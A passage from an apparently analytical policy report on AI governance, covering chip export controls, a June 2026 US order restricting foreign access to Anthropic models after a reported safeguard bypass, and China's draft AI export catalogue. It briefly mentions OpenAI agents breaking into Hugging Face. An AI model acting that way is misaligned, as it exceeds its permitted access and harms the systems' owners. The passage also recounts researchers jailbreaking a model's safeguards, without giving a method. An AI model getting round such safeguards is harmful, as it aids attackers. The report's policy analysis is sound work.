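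Trahan is already rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

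His support would still be useful. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. In the outgoing Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so both parties have some interest. Anthropic's draft apparently has no sponsor yet. A Democratic majority will be hard to persuade to accept the draft's override of state laws, because Democrats have mostly resisted weakening the rules in California, New York and Illinois.

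## Export controls on chips and computing power

While Congress debates new powers over models, the Commerce Department already has legal power over the chips that developers need to train and run them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before anyone sends advanced chips to certain countries, and can refuse to grant one. A developer without enough chips can't train a frontier model, and can serve fewer customers with the models it has.

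The chip rules use computing power as a proxy for capability, as the state laws do, but they apply before a model exists and depend on the buyer's nationality. They do not consider whether a model is safe, so a careful Chinese laboratory faces the same limits as a careless one. The rules would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI is an American company.

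### How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation*

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips typically work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the score comes out roughly the same at either length. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under an earlier version of the limits, performs about 148 trillion:

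*H200: 990 × 16 = 15,840*

*H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368*

A chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists the H200 at about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, and the H20 at about 2,400, roughly half of it.

When the controls began in October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded set thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that officials thought AI capability depended on how powerful the chips were and how many a developer could connect. Nvidia responded with the A800, which processed data as fast as its A100 but exchanged data with other chips too slowly to need a licence.

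In October 2023, BIS replaced the communication test with *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). A chip with a TPP below 4,800 still falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 8, so the strictest controls apply. Without this test, a company could have sold a powerful chip as two smaller ones. The H20 falls below the density threshold because its TPP of 2,368 is spread over about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

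TPP leaves out memory speed, which strongly affects how quickly a model can answer users. The H20 has fast memory, so it is more useful for running models than its TPP score suggests. BIS later extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the aim of the 2022 controls shortly before they began. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* notes that the controls were unusual because they targeted one country and covered essentially commercial goods.

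Chinese buyers could get around export controls on China by ordering through other countries, so in 2023 BIS extended its licensing requirements to more than 40 countries. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not buy advanced chips, and most other countries could buy up to a cap.

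Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts the default cap at 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 chips like the H200. A country could raise its cap by up to 100% by giving the US government satisfactory security commitments. The rule was also meant to keep most large data centres in the United States and allied countries. To build beyond the caps elsewhere, companies from top-tier countries had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in those countries.

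Seven Republican senators warned that these limits would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, which took eighteen months. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls on China remained in force.

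### H200 sales to China

Policy on China then changed several times within a year. By April 2025 the administration required a licence even for the H20, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion. In July the administration signalled that it would grant those licences. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

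The criteria followed on 15 January 2026 in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications, but now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also show that:

- American customers have enough of the product and will not wait longer for their orders
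- production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers
- shipments to China and Macau will be at most half of the product's shipments to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country

Most of these conditions protect American customers' supply. Existing bans on military use still apply, but an exporter doesn't have to say how the buyer will test its models or what safeguards the models will have. BIS said the change was needed to maintain American "technological superiority", much the same aim Sullivan had given for denying China the chips. Meanwhile, Congress was moving to restrict remote access to similar chips. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the United States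 was sending mixed signals about its goals.

Licensing records are normally confidential, but Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released some on 19 November 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says support China's military, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026).

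Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia says it has "since stopped shipping" H200s to China, but that leaves it unclear whether the company shipped any after the records end.

The quantities would have mattered if the chips had arrived. Assume that a training run uses 40% of a chip's rated speed. Alibaba's 75,000 H200s could then perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in

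*10^26 / (75,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days*

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the Commerce Department conducted "any serious national security review" before approving the chip export licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

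A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could often rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. The October 2023 rule had barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention computing time.

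The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides computing power of more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers computing power rented through an intermediary. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

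Converting the limits into H200s shows how much they differ in scale. The last row treats every approved chip as an H200.

| Rule or decision | Total TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Licence line for a single chip | 4,800 | Less than a third of one |
| Data centre trigger, November 2026 | 12 million | About 760 |
| Diffusion Rule's default cap for a country | 790 million | About 50,000 |
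| Approvals for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | About 14 billion | About 880,000 |

The government had thus approved sales to China of more than 17 times the amount the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country such as India by default. The trigger for rented computing is low by comparison. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 760 H200s would take more than a year to reach the European Union's 10^25 threshold.

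Linked data centres count as one, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would help it run models more than train them, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly.

Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule presumes knowledge if the data centre won't provide enough information. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some approved or American-owned companies. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if companies file a report. This is one of the few places where the chip rules depend on what the computing power is used for.

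The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS claims that its 2023 wording always covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that a service providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would seem not to have needed if it already had that power.

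Companies responded quickly anyway. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The rule also tightened licensing for foreign factories that make advanced chips to Chinese designs, and Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences.

### The defence bill

Congress may put some of these limits into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package. The final text was not yet public and neither chamber had passed it, though Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

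- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A late change lets companies such as the Dutch firm ASML service restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

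Eastland reports that the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so a ban on Blackwell and newer chips would still allow case-by-case approval of H200 exports.

### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence that the controls restrict China is how much its companies still want American chips. If domestic chips were as good and as plentiful, these companies would have had little reason to seek 3.4 million American ones or to rent others abroad. The figure probably overstates what they would have bought, since a company that expects a partial approval has a reason to ask for more than it wants. Moonshot's cancelled lease is firmer evidence because it was an actual contract to rent American chips.

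Chinese chips have improved. Tomás (2025), in *AI Infra Insights*, reports that in April 2025 Huawei was preparing mass shipments of its 910C, which combines two older chips and reportedly performs about as well as Nvidia's H100. That is a real achievement, since the H100 has about the same TPP as the H200. But a national supply depends on quantity as well as quality, and the 910C's performance reveals little about how many Huawei can make. MUFG judges that the United States and its allies still have enormous advantages in chip design, manufacturing equipment and high-end production.

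Smuggling is harder to assess because successful smugglers hide their sales. The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, suggests that enforcement was slow. Megaspeed was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, until 23 November 2026. By then, reports had emerged that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. These reports had embarrassed Nvidia and helped build support for the defence bill's chip provisions.

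Tracking chips could make smuggling them harder. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips.

Even a large shortage of chips may translate into only a modest delay, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If two developers have the same methods but one has less computing power, a rough estimate of the delay is

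*delay in years = log(ratio of computing power) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)*

If, for illustration, efficiency tripled each year, a developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power would be about 15 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 25 months behind. At the same rate, the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimates for open models, many of them Chinese, would correspond to only about a 1.4-fold gap in computing power.

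The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China without keeping Chinese models far behind. The gap may be small partly because Chinese developers rent chips and partly because they copy the answers of American models. The November rule addresses the renting but not the copying. Because the earlier controls did not restrict rentals, their results are weak evidence of what tighter controls would achieve.

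### A larger lead or a stronger rival

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the American advantage China will find hardest to match, and that selling chips gives that advantage away. Delay can also help safety, whether or not the United States wins an AI race, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and slowing them would give defenders a longer head start.

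Critics reply that the controls speed up the competition they are meant to prevent. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that they have accelerated Chinese investment in domestic alternatives and may have cost American firms revenue that pays for research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a similar argument about American influence. In remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*, he compared American AI technology to the dollar and said it should be "the global standard". Nvidia profits from every sale, but developers who build their software around its chips may indeed find it costly to switch.

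The claim about lost sales is well supported, since the 2025 restrictions cost Nvidia and AMD billions of dollars. The claim about substitution is harder to test. Chinese investment rose after the controls began, but China had other reasons to want its own chips and could keep making them even if it were allowed to buy H200s. The reversals of 2025 probably strengthened those reasons, because Chinese buyers lost access to a chip in April and regained it in July, which gave them cause not to depend on it.

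The Asia Society discusses a compromise in which the performance limit rises as American chips improve. This would bring back the sliding-scale approach Sullivan rejected in 2022. Suppose China could always buy chips a quarter as powerful as the best American ones. If Chinese developers could buy only as many chips as American developers do, they would have about a quarter of the computing power and, by the earlier formula, stay about 15 months behind. Without a limit on numbers, they could buy four times as many chips and close most of the gap, though they would need more electricity and more complex data centres.

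## Export controls on the models themselves

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used the law behind its chip controls to require a licence before any foreigner could use either of two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. In October, China proposed export licences for its own advanced models, but took nearly the opposite view of what counts as an export.

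### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected defenders. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold back its latest models.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of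 the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

Americans could still use the models under the order, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. Knowing a user's location wasn't enough, because a French student in Boston on a visa would count as a foreign person, while a French-born permanent resident also in Boston would not. The order took effect immediately, so the company shut off both models for all customers that day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider what controls they would need to establish users' nationality.

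The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with officials and Amazon. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, while Fable remained unavailable to the public.

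The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more ordinary coding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
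- to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research and government testing
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security and evaluation standard

Anthropic does not say the government demanded these commitments in return for lifting the order, and the commitments partly continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation. In an announcement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No law required such approval. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

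### A safeguard failure and a nationality rule

A weakness in Fable's safeguards reportedly prompted the order, but the order restricted who could access the model's capabilities. It applied to Canadian programmers with no interest in hacking but not to American criminals, who could have used the bypass as easily as foreign ones.

The hypothetical attackers from earlier sections show the difference. Suppose that fifteen of the twenty attempts each year come from foreigners and five from Americans, and that a bypass gives all of them the model's help. The expected number of successful attacks under each response is then:

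| Response | Calculation | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 × 5% | 1.00 |
| Bar foreigners, with perfect enforcement | (5 × 5%) + (15 × 1%) | 0.40 |
| Bar foreigners, but ten of them use American accounts | (15 × 5%) + (5 × 1%) | 0.80 |
| Repair the filter so that it stops nine in ten attackers | (2 × 5%) + (18 × 1%) | 0.28 |
| Switch the model off | 20 × 1% | 0.20 |

With these invented figures, a repaired filter does more than even a perfect ban on foreigners. Switching the model off does the most, but it also prevents all legitimate use.

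Transformer argues that the government wanted a general shutdown, and that officials knew Anthropic could comply in no other way. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That reason applies to domestic attackers as well as foreign ones, so it supports Transformer's reading, although it doesn't prove that officials foresaw the shutdown. The June exemptions also fit this reading, because they gave selected defenders a head start, much as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing.

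The danger posed by the bypass is disputed. Anthropic says its tests showed that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the Chinese Kimi series. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do with other AI models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the new filter was needed before Fable could return.

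The government's best answer is that the bypass was a warning. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using one of the most capable hacking tools in existence, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials could reasonably have worried that a small gap would lead attackers to a larger one. That worry would also explain why they restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5, since a complete bypass of GPT-5.5 would presumably give attackers a less capable tool.

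Some critics suspected retaliation instead. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of the administration denied any connection. The letter gave no reasons, so either account is hard to rule out.

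Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the order had been based on such scores, it would have applied a safety-based criterion, and Anthropic would have known roughly what it had to fix. One weakness is that the existing tools include other AI models, so the same jailbreak would be rated less serious as dangerous models spread.

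### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to American companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to require a licence for dealings with particular buyers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

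Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation under which the department can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia

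Either ground could support the order only if the models were something the department can control. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified the items for which Fable and Mythos were required. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights but not whole models, and the administration had abandoned it a year earlier.

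Giving someone access also had to count as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a prompt releases either. The user sends and receives text but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release on its own, because it reveals nothing.

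BIS had similarly held in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website when it restricted Anthropic's models. The Remote Access Security Act, then pending in Congress, would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes writes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim.

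The order's worldwide reach is a separate problem. Concern about Chinese or Russian military intelligence would justify keeping the models from those services and from anyone likely to pass them on, but it does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every programmer in Canada. The section on emerging technologies fits a worldwide order better because it concerns the technology rather than its buyers, but the department would still have to show that remote use is an export.

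The government's strongest legal argument is based on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce Fable's abilities by training on enough of its answers, selling those answers may gradually transfer the technology. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be far easier than this reconstruction. A bigger difficulty for the government is that its argument applies to every commercial model. If answers that could train a rival are exports, American companies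 have been exporting controlled technology to most of the world for years without anyone asking for a licence.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, which Harvard Law Review also discusses, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop an item the rules already cover. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole, including answers unrelated to any controlled item. The department would have a better case if it restricted specified kinds of output, or published a control that set technical thresholds for all developers. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations already contain a temporary category that BIS could use for this.

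Sanctions law wouldn't clearly have served the government better. The Treasury already uses emergency powers to ban providing some cloud services to Russia, and those powers are broader than export controls in some respects. But they exclude "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

The administration can also defend its action on practical grounds. The order that created the voluntary review was only ten days old, its classified tests did not yet exist, and no statute let officials suspend a dangerous model. Even Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it does so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. These are good reasons to give officials that power, as the FRONTIER Act would, but they do not show that officials already had it.

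### The lawsuit that ended without an answer

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the shutdown had cut off Legion's development team in Canada. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models' output was informational material. It said it would also seek a preliminary order to stop the government from enforcing the restrictions. Anthropic did not join the case.

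Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was also worried about the precedent. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes him asking what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. But the department lifted the order a week after he sued, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims.

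*Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a decision on whether remote use of a model is an export. A challenge to the next order could end the same way. An eighteen-day suspension does real damage to a small company, but it can easily end before a court hears full arguments. The developer has the most at stake and knows the technology best, but it may be reluctant to sue because it needs the government's goodwill for its next release. During the dispute, Anthropic publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve it.

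### China's draft catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published their own proposal on 16 October. Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, five are in biomedicine and 12 are in solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

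According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China's prohibited exports include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance agents for use in such systems, and large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Exports that need a licence include the core technology of the largest or best models, AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, and some agents, chip designs and computing clusters.

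That core technology covers weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods of training and running a model efficiently. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a model comes under the rule if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations

No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have met the first test, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. At least four models, including Kimi K3, met the second. The difference arises because many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of themselves for each token. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The compute formula counts only the parameters in use:

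*6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP*

The model is far below the compute threshold but above the parameter threshold. A parameter threshold therefore suits the Chinese industry better, although a developer could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is much vaguer. The draft does not name an official ranking, and a model could qualify through its overall performance, its performance on specialised tasks, how heavily people use it, how efficiently it was trained, or its safety. A model could need an export licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world. This makes sense if Beijing wants to keep valuable technology in China, but it would be a strange way to limit dangerous models.

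The ministry gives safety as a reason for the controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's concern that terrorists or other malicious groups could use these technologies against critical systems, and its aim of keeping AI under human control. ChinaTalk finds two purposes in the draft, protecting intellectual property and state security, and judges that the rules on frontier models mainly serve the first. The ministry's explanation of what counts as an export supports that judgement.

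| How a foreign user gets the model | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft, for models in the licensed group |
|---|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | Licence required | Not an export |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| On the user's own servers | Licence required | Export; licence required |
| By downloading published weights | Did not arise | Automatic licence to publish; no control once public |

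The last column follows the ministry's published answers, which IT之家 reproduces in full. The answers depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. When a user in Brazil sends a question to a server in China, the model stays in China, so there is no export. The ministry gave this answer only for models in the licensed group, so it is less clear how it would treat remote use of a prohibited model.

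Under this draft, a developer would need an export licence to install a model with dangerous hacking ability on a foreign hospital's servers, but apparently not to rent the same model to a foreign criminal through its API. Unless other Chinese rules govern who may use the API, the draft protects the technology from copying much better than it protects the public from misuse.

The catalogue was still a draft in early December, after comments had closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said on 1 December that the ministries had yet to settle the final scope, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal.

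The registration requirement has been in force since 16 October. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers unfinished deals. The foreign-control category resembles the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects the registrations to give Beijing better data for deciding what to license.

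China's process has been more open than the American one. China published its proposed thresholds, explained them and asked for comments, while Anthropic received a confidential letter on a Friday evening and had to comply at once. But the Chinese rules would be long-lasting and would give officials wide discretion over the ranking test and which licences to grant.

### Hosted models and open weights

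For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an export control can take effect within hours and officials can reverse it as quickly, as the events of June showed. But the control can't easily separate users by nationality. Checking passports would exclude many honest people who don't want to share their documents, and would do little about foreign attackers who log in through an American company's account. It also wouldn't prevent misuse by Americans.

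Restricting one company's model also leaves equivalent models available elsewhere. If Anthropic's account is right, anyone who lost access to Fable in June could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7. The order would have been more useful for restricting access to abilities that only Mythos-class models had, and only until rivals caught up.

The legal case for controlling weights is much stronger than the case for controlling remote use. Someone who receives a model's weights and architecture has a complete working copy, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign national access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The Commerce Department could therefore more plausibly require a licence before an American company installed a model on a foreign customer's computers, although this requirement would not prevent theft.

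Publication is harder to control, because American export rules exempt widely disseminated software and China's draft exempts AI technology that is already public. These exemptions are sensible, since a licence requirement can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and researchers need to know they can work with it. But they also give developers a reason to publish before a control takes effect. ChinaTalk warns that the draft gives Chinese companies an incentive to rush out models that would exceed the thresholds. Even after the rule is final, a Chinese developer could expect an automatic licence to publish weights, which the ministry says would let most such exports go ahead as soon as the company reports them. To keep a dangerous open-weight model from foreign attackers, either government would have to test the model and refuse permission before the weights went online.

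## Technological dominance as the aim of policy

Export controls can keep a dangerous technology from people who would misuse it, or a valuable one from competitors. Since January 2025, American AI policy has put more weight on keeping valuable technology from competitors. Its declared aim is dominance, meaning that the United States should have the best AI and the rest of the world should use it. Under this *dominance framing*, officials judge a rule mainly by whether it helps the country stay ahead, and they expect the benefits of a safety measure to justify any delay it causes.

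### Three different aims

In July 2025, senior officials introduced President Trump's AI Action Plan by saying the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". They compared it to the space race and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits (Today Headline's *US-China race takes center stage as Trump defines AI policy*). David Sacks told reporters that the goal was to win the AI race (CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*). A year later, Commerce Department official David Fogel called it a race that America "has to win" (IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

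The space race had an obvious finish, a landing on the Moon. Winning in AI can mean at least three things:

- being first to reach a new capability
- selling the systems that other countries adopt
- denying capability to rivals

A country can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, an American company might build the first model with some new ability while most of the world uses a cheaper Chinese one. The Action Plan included all three. AFP's *Trump's AI plan prioritizes deregulation to boost US dominance* (2025) reports that it called for stronger export controls on AI computing technology and a government campaign to win overseas markets. Many individual measures serve one aim at the expense of another.

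| Measure | Being first | Selling | Denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China | Mixed: the revenue can fund research, but rivals train faster | Helps | Hurts |
| Require licences for chips sent to Malaysia or Brazil | Little direct effect | Hurts sales to local companies | Helps |
| Bar foreigners from a model such as Fable 5 | Costs the developer revenue | Hurts | Helps until a rival matches the model |
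| Publish an American model's weights | Lets rivals build on the work | Helps | Hurts |

Officials cited American leadership both for refusing China advanced chips in 2022 and for selling it better ones in 2026, so that aim is of little help in choosing between the two policies.

### The export programme and the "national champions"

The main effort to sell American AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The order's aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models". The programme promotes packages with five layers, which ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists as hardware, data systems, models, security measures and industry-specific applications. One consortium could therefore sell a foreign health ministry everything from chips to a hospital scheduling tool.

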